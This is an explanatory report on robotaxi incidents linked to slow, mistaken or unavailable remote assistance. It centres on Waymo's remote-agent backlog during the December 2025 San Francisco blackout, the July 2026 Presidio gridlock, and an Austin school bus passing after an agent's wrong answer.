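# Robotaxi incidents traced to slow, mistaken or unavailable remote guidance

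## How a robotaxi gets help from remote staff

A robotaxi is a taxi with nobody at the wheel. Its automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that steer, brake and track what is happening on the road. Waymo runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States. Its whole fleet had 4,488 vehicles in November 2026, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Tesla and Zoox run smaller services.

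All of these companies employ people, sometimes on another continent, who help when the ADS is unsure how to proceed. The help usually takes seconds, and nobody in the street notices. Sometimes it has been late, wrong or unavailable, and the results have included blocked intersections, traffic violations, delayed emergency crews and crashes.

Remote staff nearly always help by giving advice. Remote assistance is information or advice that a person elsewhere gives to a vehicle in driverless operation while the automated driving system (ADS) continues to drive. Federal investigators use this definition in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). It comes from J3016, the vocabulary standard of the engineering body SAE International. The person who responds is called a remote assistance agent, though companies have their own job titles,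 such as Zoox's "TeleGuidance tactician". In direct remote driving, by contrast, a person elsewhere, called the teleoperator, steers, accelerates and brakes. The current definition from the British standards body BSI (2023) refers to safety-critical intervention, from beyond line of sight, in how a vehicle drives. Its March 2022 definition, adapted from J3016, was "real-time performance of the dynamic driving task by a remote driver", where the dynamic driving task is the moment-to-moment work of driving.

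### One request, from doubt to answer

A request normally starts with the ADS. Waymo's head of operations wrote in *Advice, not control* (2026) that the company's agents respond to specific questions rather than watching over particular cars and stepping in when something looks wrong. Some questions are trivial, such as whether a cabin is clean, while others concern the driving. In letters that seven companies sent to Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026, Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, gave the example of an unusual road closure, and Motional described a vehicle stuck behind a temporary blockage in a pickup area. A confirmation request is a question the ADS sends before it goes ahead, such as whether a stopped school bus has active signals.

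Remote staff can help only if the ADS sends them a question. Philip Koopman, an engineer who specializes in autonomous vehicle safety, made this point in AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*. He considers frequent calls for help a matter of cost. He sees the danger in a vehicle that should call for help but keeps driving with an error its software has not detected.

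The car's behavior in the meantime varies. Motional told Markey that its vehicles are usually stationary or moving very slowly during a session. Waymo's ADS keeps making its own decisions while a request is open, and it resolves the vast majority of its questions before an agent replies. But some questions do hold the car in place. In a filing with California's utilities commission, Waymo (2026) said that its cars may ask for confirmation at a traffic light that has lost power and then wait until an agent has dealt with the request. A slow answer therefore leaves the car standing at the intersection.

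The question travels over a wireless link, together with views from the car's cameras. Waymo puts the median one-way delay at about 150 milliseconds for its American centers and 250 for its centers abroad. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, gives delays of 200 milliseconds at Nuro, 300 from vehicle to agent at Motional, and a worst case of 500 at May Mobility. It also cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that nobody has established a comparable limit for remote assistance. A half-second delay hardly matters when the car is stopped and waiting.

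Losing the link altogether matters much more. Waymo wrote that its vehicles can then keep driving and find an appropriate place to pull over, and Nuro wrote that its vehicles automatically come to a safe state. Markey's office objects that this assumes the ADS can get off the road without the missing guidance. The objection has some force when the problem the car needed help with also keeps it from reaching the curb.

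Waymo's software sends each request to a free agent certified for that type of question, and the average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds". In February 2026 the company had about 70 agents on duty at any moment for some 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. That ratio can be enough because sessions are short and most cars don't need help at any given moment. The system comes under strain when many cars have the same problem at once and no agent is free. Zoox told Markey that it tracks how busy its staff are and will call in more of them, move sessions to another center or take robotaxis out of service. Outsiders can't easily judge how much spare capacity any of the companies has, because none of the seven would tell Markey how often its vehicles ask for help.

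The agent then assesses the scene. Zoox's agents see what the sensors detect and what the ADS intends to do next, while Motional's see the outside of the vehicle but not the cabin. The agent may approve a plan that the ADS has proposed or suggest a path around an obstacle. Often the agent chooses from a list; a Waymo statement reproduced in The Autopian describes many of the questions as multiple choice. Choosing from a list is quick, but the answer can be wrong. An agent may know nothing of the street beyond a few camera images and may misread them, or the scene may change before the answer arrives.

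### What the ADS does with the answer

Every company that wrote to Markey says its ADS makes the final decision. May Mobility's system must validate each suggestion and can reject, adjust or delay it. Waymo gives the example of a car that held off taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. A best practice from the industry consortium AVSC (2023) likewise describes remote assistance as guidance without direct control of the vehicle.

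An ADS's ability to reject remote advice protects against some errors much better than others. It can reject a path that runs through a cyclist, because its own sensors detect the cyclist. It is much less able to catch a wrong answer to a factual question, because it sent the question when its own reading was uncertain. In Austin, Texas, in January 2026, a Waymo car asked whether the vehicle ahead was a school bus with active signals. An agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, the NTSB found. The safer reading of the incident seems to be that a check for collisions does not verify the agent's factual answers. Markey's office goes further and takes the incident as a reason to doubt that these systems disregard dangerous advice.

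Sometimes a car cannot act on good advice, and somebody has to move it. Most remote staff cannot do this. Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro and Zoox all rule out remote driving. Tesla allows it as a last resort, at no more than 10 mph. Specially trained Waymo staff can use a tool to prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, from a lane of a fast road onto the shoulder. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used the tool outside training. Waymo says this is not remote driving, but its January filing said staff can "remotely reposition" the car, which is fairly close to remote driving.

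The remaining option is manual retrieval, in which a person goes to the car and drives or tows it away. Waymo has a Roadside Assistance team for this and also uses towing firms. A police officer can also move the car once remote staff have authorized the switch to manual driving. *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (Axios, 2026) describes an officer at the scene of a shooting who took about 30 seconds to get into a Waymo car, then nearly a minute, in contact with the company, to disengage the ADS and drive the car into a garage. Waymo said the whole episode took under three minutes. A retrieval crew that has to cross a city in traffic will rarely be that fast.

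### Why a safe stop can be a hazard

When an ADS cannot continue a trip, it is designed to reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash, ideally out of traffic. A car stopped on a wide shoulder with its hazard lights on clearly qualifies, but it is disputed whether a car stopped in a live traffic lane does.

A 2022 analysis from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society examines how J3016 uses the term "minimal risk condition". If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, no driver, human or automated, could reach the shoulder, so stopping in the lane is the best available outcome. If a collision with a deer destroys some of the sensors, the car may still be able to reach a clear shoulder, but the ADS stops in the lane because it cannot detect that the shoulder is clear. This may also count as a minimal risk condition, because J3016 lets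 the condition vary with the type of system failure. The analysis proposes separate names for what the ADS can attain and what should be expected of a vehicle in that place. Without a minimum expectation, an ADS that can only stop in its lane would always meet the standard.

California's regulations refer only to a "low-risk operating condition" that the vehicle enters when its automated driving system (ADS) fails, without specifying where it should stop. Waymo tells riders on a help page that the car will pull over or, if necessary, stop in the road when that is safest.

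A robotaxi that has stopped with its lights flashing may well be safe for the people inside, and it is unlikely to run anyone down. But the "risk" in "minimal risk condition", the term for such a stop, is the risk of a crash, not of blocking a bus or a fire engine. A stop can therefore work as designed and still close a street until a remote agent or a retrieval crew gets the car moving.

### Rider Support and the first responder hotline

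Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), which contains the company's passenger safety plan, distinguishes remote assistance from Rider Support and the first responder hotline. News reports tend to group these services together as "remote operators" or "support". Remote assistance staff respond to requests from the vehicle. Rider Support agents help passengers and typically take a call or chat within 60 seconds. They explain how to leave the car, remind people about seat belts, call 911 and arrange a replacement ride. Police, fire and ambulance crews use the first responder hotline, which they can reach through a code on the car's window.

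So a passenger's ten-minute wait for Rider Support, or a firefighter's failure to get through on the hotline, does not show that the car's own request for guidance went unanswered. But the hotline failure can keep a car where it is just as effectively as an unanswered request.

Some remote staff help both riders and vehicles. Waymo's Event Response Team, its most experienced remote staff, does this and also deals with collisions and police. At Tesla, the same operators respond to requests from the ADS and from riders.

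### The agencies and the grades of evidence

Four public bodies recur in these cases.

- The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety nationally: it investigates defects and oversees recalls, collects crash reports under its Standing General Order, and receives from manufacturers the Part 573 reports that set out a defect, its chronology and its remedy.
- The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates individual incidents, determines the probable cause and issues recommendations, which it cannot enforce.
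- The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) grants the permits to test and deploy driverless vehicles and approves the areas and conditions in which they may drive.
- The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) licenses the carrying of passengers and reviews each company's plan for their safety.

State regulators can restrict robotaxis quickly. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that California regulators took Waymo's driverless cars off the state's freeways in November 2026 after repeated incidents in construction zones, and that the company then paused freeway rides nationwide.

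What anyone can say about the part remote staff played in an incident depends on what these bodies and the companies put on record. That part is established when the company or an investigator has stated it, as the NTSB did for the agent's "No" in Austin. Even then it may not be the only cause, since the ADS in Austin also accepted the answer. It is inferred when the circumstances point to it but nobody has confirmed it. For example, if a company admits that its agents fell behind one evening, and a bystander films one of its cars stopped at a dead traffic light during those hours, a late answer is the likely but unproven explanation. It is not shown when nothing in the record supports it, however long the car was stopped.

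A stalled car belongs in the last group more often than one might think. It may have stalled because the ADS never sent a question, the ADS rejected advice that an agent sent at once, a part broke, or another vehicle is in the way, and a bystander can't tell which.

Official counts also don't reliably separate stops that needed remote help from those that didn't. California's reporting rules define a stoppage event as a stop of 120 seconds or more in which the vehicle cannot proceed without outside assistance. Waymo has told the CPUC that its totals can include ordinary waits, such as at a congested merge or behind another stationary vehicle, and that only an expert review of each stop could show whether the car needed its remote agents. Waymo has an interest in saying so, but its point is sound.

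During flooding in San Francisco on November 18, 2026, one Waymo car blocked traffic at the flooded intersection of Oak and Cole Streets and another was disabled elsewhere in the city, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. High water is enough to explain both incidents, and the article does not show that remote guidance failed.

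## Answers that came too late: the San Francisco blackout and other long waits

On Saturday, December 20, 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo cars stopped at intersections around the city with their hazard lights flashing. This is the best-documented case of remote guidance that came too late, because Waymo has said that requests from its cars piled up and its agents answered late. Waymo's account establishes that late answers contributed to the stoppages that evening as a whole, but the evidence for any particular car is weaker.

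### The blackout by the clock

Waymo gave its chronology in a response filed with the CPUC on January 30, 2026. Some traffic signals had failed by noon, but by Waymo's account its cars had no notable trouble with them for the next five hours. At about 3 p.m. the company began calling cars back, but only because its own depots had lost power. At about 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose far above their usual volume, agents took longer to answer, and some of the waiting cars stood still at dark intersections. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its ride service and hurried to park the cars or bring them in. Rides resumed the next day, except where the power was still out.

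The *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency also filed on behalf of the city's fire, police and emergency management departments, include city records that show trouble earlier than that. Firefighters got the call to the substation at 2:18 p.m. The first crew arrived two minutes later and had to move a Waymo car that was blocking traffic so that more units could get in. From about 3 p.m. the city's 911 dispatchers were phoning Waymo's first responder hotline about disabled cars.

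A backlog that began at 5 p.m. doesn't explain either event. No evidence shows that a late answer kept the car at the substation. It may have stopped because of the emergency scene itself, or for a reason nobody recorded.

The city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended rides. A suspension stops new trips, but it doesn't move a car already waiting at an intersection, and a car on its way to a depot may have to cross several more dark signals.

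It is also unclear what prompted the suspension. In its filing, Waymo attributes it to conditions on the streets. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) quotes Mayor Daniel Lurie as saying that the company took its cars off the road after he called its chief executive. Both accounts may be true, since Lurie did not say when he called.

### Why the cars asked, and why they waited

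Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and then take turns. The company said in a December 23 blog post, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday.

But a car that was uncertain could also send a confirmation request and wait for the answer. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was new, and found they worked well enough in smaller outages. The checks were meant to keep an uncertain car out of the intersection, so letting it go ahead without an answer would have defeated their purpose.

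Waymo has not listed what made its cars uncertain, but one passenger's experience suggests a possible trigger. *Waymos Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (Bloomberg, in Transport Topics, 2025) reports the account of Michele Riva, an engineer who works in artificial intelligence. Riva said the car kept moving through quieter streets, even with people crossing, but stopped a minute from home in front of a very busy intersection with dead lights and many pedestrians. A four-way stop depends on people taking turns, and a steady stream of pedestrians doesn't leave an obvious turn for a car. At some intersections, police were also directing traffic by hand, which overrides the four-way-stop rule.

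When a single signal fails, the check causes little delay because one or two cars send a request and an agent answers in seconds. On December 20, hundreds of cars were driving among dark signals, and under the same cautious rule all their requests went to the same pool of agents.

### What the 1,593 stops were

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They had 1,593 stoppages of at least two minutes each. In over 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo at first claimed that the stoppage data was confidential, then chose to release these totals.

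Several accounts mistake the number of stops for the number of cars. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) describes more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, and Local News Matters reported that over 1,500 became inoperable. These figures can't be right, because only 829 cars were in the area at any point that day, and Axios put Waymo's entire San Francisco fleet at about 1,000. A car that stopped at four intersections counts four times. The average was 1.9 stops per car, and some cars may not have stopped at all.

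The remaining stops, just under 4%, ended in manual retrieval. Four percent of 1,593 is 63.7, and the published counts of retrievals come out very close to that:

- SFCTA reported at least 63, of which first responders handled at least two.
- SFMTA, working only from Waymo's percentage, assumed as many as 64.
- A Waymo spokesman told KQED of 62 retrievals by the company's roadside crews or tow trucks, and two cases in which first responders moved a car.

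Strictly, "over 96%" means at most 63 retrievals. The extra one could be a car outside the hours or area that the filing covers, or a result of rounding, and the difference is too small to matter. More importantly, Waymo's total includes cars that had already parked out of the flow of traffic, so it does not mean that 63 lanes were blocked. The city, however, documented at least four incidents in which first responders moved a car, twice as many as Waymo knew of, and it believes its staff were too busy to record them all.

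Not all of the stops happened at dark signals. Waymo's totals can include routine waits, and the company also points to erratic driving by other people and heavy traffic caused by the outage. Late answers therefore held cars for two minutes or more in that area at most 1,593 times, and possibly far fewer.

The count also treats a three-minute stop the same as a fifty-minute one, though the length of a stop matters more to anybody stuck behind the car. SFCTA reports that Waymo's representatives, at a hearing of city supervisors in March 2026, declined to disclose how long the disabled cars had obstructed traffic. The 96% figure shows that most cars got going without a tow truck, but not how soon. The 7,000 crossings have the same limitation, since Waymo did not separate the cars that crossed promptly from those that crossed after a long wait.

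### How a small shortfall becomes a long wait

Waymo has not said how many requests arrived per minute or how many its agents could answer. An example with invented figures shows the effect that a modest gap between the two can have.

Suppose cars send 20 requests a minute and agents answer 15. The backlog grows by five requests a minute. After 55 minutes, roughly the time between the surge and the suspension of service, 5 × 55 = 275 requests are waiting. If agents answer them in order at 15 a minute, the last car waits about 18 minutes.

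Agents in this example answer each request as quickly as they would on a quiet afternoon, so the delay comes entirely from the queue. If the cars sent only 15 requests a minute, the queue would not grow. How early the company acts also matters. Ten minutes into the surge, only 50 requests are waiting, and the last car would get its answer in a little over three minutes. If the company waits until minute 55 to act, its agents will need another 18 minutes to clear the queue, even if no new requests arrive.

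A real backlog can't keep growing like this. A car waiting at an intersection for an answer doesn't reach the next dark signal and send another request, so new requests slow down as more cars stop. And if each car has one such request open at a time, the queue can't be longer than the number of cars on the road. That number was at most 829 in the affected area, and presumably lower at any given moment. The 275 in the example would already be a third of 829.

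Blocked cars and poor sorting of requests can also make a backlog worse. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith noted in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the robotaxis in the pictures from that Saturday were blocking other robotaxis. If an agent answers the second car in such a line, it still can't move until somebody answers the first. Smith also suspected that the industry's systems for sorting and assigning requests were not good enough, and that a poor system could cause spiraling delays beyond those caused by a shortage of staff. Waymo confirmed the backlog after Smith first wrote, but it did not explain in what order its agents had handled the requests, so his suspicion is reasonable but unconfirmed.

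### An ambulance, a fire and a telephone queue

Fire department dispatch records list three incidents in which Waymo cars got in the way that day. One involved the car at the substation. The other two came after 5 p.m., when Waymo's agents were behind on requests.

An ambulance set out at 5:14 p.m. for an address near Natoma and 7th Streets, but a disabled Waymo car stopped it on the way, and it arrived 40 minutes late. City staff called Waymo's hotline at 5:28 to have the car moved. They called again at 5:55, when Waymo says it suspended service, to ask when a field team would arrive.

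At 5:32 p.m. firefighters were on their way to a fire near Saint Louis Alley and Grant Avenue. The first unit got there in four minutes, but a Waymo car fully blocking Grant Avenue delayed another unit. At 5:32 the city also sent robotaxi companies an electronic message to avoid the area, and it sent a second at 5:37. A dispatcher phoned Waymo at 5:43 and was still on hold at 5:53.

The backlog may have caused both blockages, since the timing fits, but no published record shows that either car had an unanswered request. The city's call records do show that Waymo was slow to answer the telephone. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, most of it on hold. One call took 53 minutes. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* describes this as a 53-minute wait before anybody at Waymo answered,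 while SFMTA says only that most of the 53 minutes was spent on hold.

The cars' own requests seem to have slowed the hotline too. Waymo told the supervisors that the surge had delayed its answers there. The surge can't be the only cause, because the hotline had failed before. On June 8, 2025, dispatchers made five calls, totaling 38 minutes, without an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

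Passengers also had to wait for customer support. Riva spent about three minutes trying to reach it from the stationary car, then gave up and walked the last couple of blocks.

The wider effects on the city are harder to measure. SFMTA found 42 separate reports of incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a stopped Waymo car blocked a city transit vehicle, and one of these vehicles was delayed by 41 minutes. SFMTA thinks these numbers are too low because staff put their ordinary duties ahead of paperwork. It also concedes that it often can't separate the harm done by the stopped cars from that done by the blackout. The 911 center took 3,978 calls that day, compared with 2,785 on an average day, but the large majority had nothing to do with robotaxis.

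Waymo's description was milder. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) quotes a Waymo representative who acknowledged, at a CPUC conference in January, a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed first responders. The fire department's records include three incidents, which is a small number, but one of them delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.

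### Did the mobile network fail?

In the first days after the blackout, the leading explanation was instead that the cars had lost contact with the people who were supposed to help them. Axios reported that the outage had knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic lights, and that experts suspected this cause. Smith, who was openly speculating, likewise said that no advice could reach the cars if all wireless communication was down. Smith raised a third possibility, that agents could reach the cars but the ADS rejected everything they suggested.

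Waymo's later account suggests there was no general loss of contact, since its agents could not have faced a surge of requests unless many cars were still connected. SFist's *Supervisor Mahmood Calls for Hearings Into Waymo* (2025) reports the company's position that the only problem was excessive caution at intersections without signals, and that its cars can operate without a wireless connection. The January 30 filing does not attribute any of the stops to a lost connection.

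Individual cars may still have lost their mobile connection where reception was bad, but neither Waymo's filing nor the city's records show that any did. They also don't show that any advice was rejected.

### Koopman's charge and Waymo's reply

Safety engineer Philip Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the episode an "operational management failure," saying that Waymo could not help so many cars at once and should have suspended service as soon as they started having trouble.

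In the same article, Waymo first said that the utility's infrastructure failure was significant and that the company was committed to making its technology adjust to traffic during such events. In its January filing, it called the circumstances a novel challenge and maintained that they raised no safety or reliability issue for the CPUC to address in its current rulemaking. Its tone had changed by the March hearing, where Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response program, told the supervisors that the company took full responsibility for the gaps in communication on the evening of the blackout.

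According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo told the hearing that it did not immediately cancel trips in progress and pause the service because its protocol is to get riders safely to their destinations. That is a fair reason to finish trips already under way, but Waymo could have done so while refusing new ones. The protocol doesn't explain why the company kept the service open for nearly an hour after requests had surged.

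The word "novel" is also open to challenge. Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser who now directs a robotics center at George Mason University, told Axios that the blackout was not an edge case because California loses power all the time. Waymo had been through smaller outages, but had never had so many cars on the road during such a large one. The company was better placed than anyone to foresee this, since it knew how fast its fleet was growing and how its cars behaved at dark signals.

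Koopman seems largely right, but management and software problems are not clearly separate here. The agents were overloaded because the software sent them a request whenever a car was uncertain at a dark signal, and Waymo had kept that rule as its fleet grew. More staff would have shortened the queue, and so would software that requested help less often.

At the hearing, Supervisor Bilal Mahmood was incredulous that Waymo would rely on operators in the Philippines during a San Francisco emergency. Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at Waymo, replied that their location had made no difference. This is convincing as far as delay is concerned, because the link to Waymo's centers abroad is only about a tenth of a second slower than the link to its American ones, and the cars were waiting for minutes. Jain was less convincing in saying that Waymo analyzes demand in detail and can increase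 the supply of remote assistance to match, because it plainly did not increase the supply enough on December 20.

### What Waymo changed

The company made changes at several points in the chain.

- **Surge alerts.** A sudden rise in requests about dead signals now triggers an internal alert, so that staff can act sooner. Waymo told the CPUC in January that this was already working.
- **Marking a blackout region.** Staff can mark part of a city as being without power. The cars inside it then have more context for a dark signal and send fewer requests.
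- **Triage.** SFCTA reports that Waymo created a triage-type system for deciding which operational problems to deal with first.
- **The hotline.** Waymo also increased the training of the people who answer calls from emergency crews.

Marking the region looks like the most valuable of these because it reduces the number of questions. In the invented example, a drop from 20 requests a minute to 15 would stop the queue from growing without adding agents. An alert only helps if somebody acts on it quickly. Triage doesn't shorten the queue, but it could move a car blocking an ambulance to the front, which would have helped a lot on December 20.

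The drawback is that cars that request confirmation less often will cross more dark intersections without a human check. Waymo says that its cars recognize dead signals confidently in most contexts, and the 7,000 crossings give that claim some support. The support would be stronger if Waymo had said how many of those crossings followed an agent's confirmation.

Cooper said that Waymo had improved its ability to staff major incidents but could not say how many people it had added. Cooper also would not commit to feeding the city's "avoid the area" messages directly into Waymo's software, as the fire and emergency management departments had recommended. In a Reuters report carried by Insurance Journal as *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Cummings called on the federal government to make sure that companies have backup remote operations for a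 catastrophic failure. California has since adopted rules on remote support.

It is not yet clear whether the changes work. San Francisco has had two more mass stoppages, but neither was a fair test, because dead traffic signals were not the reported cause of either. One happened during a holiday traffic jam in July 2026. The other happened during the flooding of November 18, when Waymo paused its service (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

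### The Fourth of July gridlock

More than 100,000 people came to see fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge on July 4, 2026, and many then tried to leave through the Presidio, a former army post with few roads in or out. Dozens of Waymo cars got stuck there, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). KQED's *SF Supervisor to Launch Inquiry on Waymo's July Fourth Traffic Meltdown* (2026) reported that more than 30 sat in the only parking area for the show. According to Trock's *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (2026), people on the scene saw cars that had not moved for as long as 20 minutes, and it took several hours to clear them all.

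The company blamed extreme congestion. It told NBC Palm Springs (2026) that some cars had run out of battery power while idling. It confirmed that tow trucks had to take these cars away, but Barmann (2026) noted in *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* that it did not say how many there were. The immediate cause on record for these cars is therefore an empty battery rather than remote guidance, since a remote agent cannot move a car without power.

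It is less certain why the cars idled for so long beforehand. Ordinary traffic explains much of the delay. The bridge was closed, and Uber calculated that at 9 p.m. two thirds of its own drivers in the Presidio were doing 10 mph or less. Uber also accused Waymo of blocking key roads. Uber competes with Waymo, but a long line of stalled cars on Edie Road, an important connector, is well documented on video. Rafael Mandelman, the president of the Board of Supervisors, considered the stalled cars one of several factors in a bad night.

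Remote guidance may have played a part, but so far only Koopman has argued that it did. Many people in the area had lost phone service, and Koopman told ABC7 that a car without communications cannot get help. Koopman also said that Waymo has only a few dozen remote assistants, too few to free 100 cars at once. After December, that suspicion is reasonable. But Waymo has not reported a backlog for July 4, and nobody has shown that requests went unanswered. The role of remote guidance is at best inferred, and for the cars with flat batteries there is no evidence of it.

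Lurie raised a separate problem in a letter to the state's transportation secretary. He wrote that "reports indicated that public safety manual overrides did not work as designed", as quoted in ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). If so, police or firefighters tried to move some of the cars themselves and couldn't. That would be a failure to hand over control of the car rather than a delay in remote guidance. In its published statement, Waymo listed big events it had supported successfully but did not address the overrides.

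### Long waits on ordinary days

Long stops also happen without a blackout or a holiday crowd, and they tend to reach the public through a single witness.

A video posted on May 20, 2026, shows a driver behind two Waymo cars that stay still while the light in front of them repeatedly turns green. Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* reports that the standoff lasted 50 minutes and that the driver sat through ten green lights before calling 911. That is far longer than the few seconds Waymo gives as its average response time, and an unanswered request for help is one possible explanation. The cars may equally have had a fault or never have asked for help, and if one was simply waiting behind the other, only the first car's stop needs explaining. The available evidence doesn't show that remote guidance contributed to the delay.

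Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, retells how two people attacked a stationary Waymo late one night in May 2026 and shattered its windshield while Sherman Watson sat in the front passenger seat. For about ten minutes, Watson could not get customer service to move the car. Waymo failed badly to help a rider who feared for his life, but the case does not show that the car itself got a slow answer. The car had an obvious reason to stay still, whatever anybody advised, because people were right up against it. Waymo has refused to give Watson its video of the attack, which might have shown more.

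Tesla's service has also drawn complaints. *Tesla's Robotaxi Falls Short With Long Waits and Stalled Rides* (2026), a June Bloomberg report carried by Insurance Journal, put the company's whole robotaxi fleet at 59 vehicles in three Texas cities. Elon Musk, its chief executive, had forecast 500 or more in the Austin area alone by the end of 2025. With so few cars, long waits for a pickup are to be expected, and they don't show how fast remote staff respond. The stalled rides are more relevant, but remote guidance has not been shown to have contributed to them either. Tesla's fleet is also too small to produce a queue on the scale of San Francisco's, because 59 cars cannot have hundreds of requests waiting if each sends one at a time.

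## Wrong answers: the Austin school bus and earlier cases

A wrong answer from a remote agent can set a car moving after it has correctly stopped. This happened in Austin, Texas, on January 12, 2026, when an agent's answer sent a Waymo car past a school bus that was loading students.

Waymo cars illegally passed Austin school buses about 25 other times that school year. Waymo traced some of these passings to a software defect, which it fixed in November 2025 and reported as a recall in December. A passing caused by the defect looks the same from the curb as one caused by a remote agent's wrong answer, and news reports often merge the two. But the software fix could not stop agents from giving wrong answers.

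### East Oltorf Street, 7:55 a.m.

The bus was heading west on East Oltorf Street and had stopped in the right lane to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing, and it had extended two stop arms, the hinged stop signs on the driver's side. The street is undivided, with two through lanes in each direction plus a turn lane. The Waymo car, a Jaguar I-Pace with nobody inside, was coming the other way in the inner lane and was the first vehicle to stop.

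The NTSB's preliminary report describes the rest of the sequence from video. Three other vehicles passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed in the outer eastbound lane. Then an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the Waymo car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind it did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and none crashed.

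Four of the six vehicles had passed the bus before the agent answered, so remote assistance did not cause most of the violations that morning. The other drivers may help explain the agent's mistake, since an agent who sees traffic flowing past a bus could conclude that it isn't loading. This is a guess, as nobody has reported what the agent was thinking.

The Texas Tribune (2026) summarized the finding as an agent incorrectly telling the car it could pass. Strictly speaking, the agent only gave the car incorrect information, and the ADS decided to go.

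The car was also driving at a time when the school district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066*, a letter from its lawyers dated November 20, 2025, demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused, but if it had agreed, the car would not have met the bus.

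### What investigators have not yet reported

The NTSB released its account on March 3, 2026, and has not determined the probable cause. The account does not cover what the agent could see, how long the agent looked, or how many seconds passed between the question and the answer.

The three westbound vehicles drove between the Waymo car and the bus, so they may have briefly blocked the car's cameras. A still image can also catch a strobing light when it is off. Neither possibility explains well how an agent could miss two extended stop arms, unless the agent had a poor view or looked only very briefly.

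The question may have contributed to the error, because it combines two questions. An agent could answer "No" because the vehicle didn't look like a school bus, which would suggest a bad view or the wrong vehicle in the frame. An agent could also recognize the bus but think its signals were off, which would suggest a problem with how the lights and stop arms were seen. The recorded answer doesn't show which mistake the agent made. Two separate questions would have shown this, and might also have made the agent look twice.

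Federal regulators were already asking about remote assistance at school buses before the wrong answer on January 12. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter dated December 3, the agency told Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance around stopped school buses, including the criteria that the ADS or an agent uses to decide that a car may proceed. It also requested video of any remote involvement in a passing, and documents on how Waymo changes the interface that its agents use. Waymo had until January 20 to respond, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

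The NTSB has since widened its investigation to include a March 25, 2026 incident in which a Waymo vehicle again passed an Austin school bus loading students, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. No published source connects a remote agent to that incident. The investigation was still open in November. Koopman estimates in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the final report is likely to take 12 to 24 months. The investigation opened on January 23, 2026, so the report would appear between January 2027 and January 2028.

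### The software defect

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a failure that could happen without a remote agent. Waymo designs its cars to avoid delaying priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. This rule is sensible when a robotaxi is blocking a bus that is trying to pull out.

A software release of August 20, 2025, which Waymo deployed broadly in mid-September, changed how the ADS predicts what other road users will do. With the new predictions, a car yielding to a stopped school bus could calculate that it was impeding the bus or another priority vehicle. It then drove on to get out of the way, although the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

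In the first known case, on September 22, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then proceeded. Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October. On October 30 a company safety committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release, and the cars received it in stages between November 5 and 17. The new software prioritizes staying stopped for a school bus with active signals over getting out of the way. Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect, all from September 25 to November 14, and knew of no collisions.

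Waymo's Safety Board decided on the recall on December 2, and the company filed it on December 10 for 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. The recall formally reported the November fix. In School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, the district complains of violations after both the November update and the December recall, as if Waymo had tried two repairs. Koopman likewise wrote that Waymo seemed to have two failed fixes. He may have had other changes in mind, but the recall filing describes only one release.

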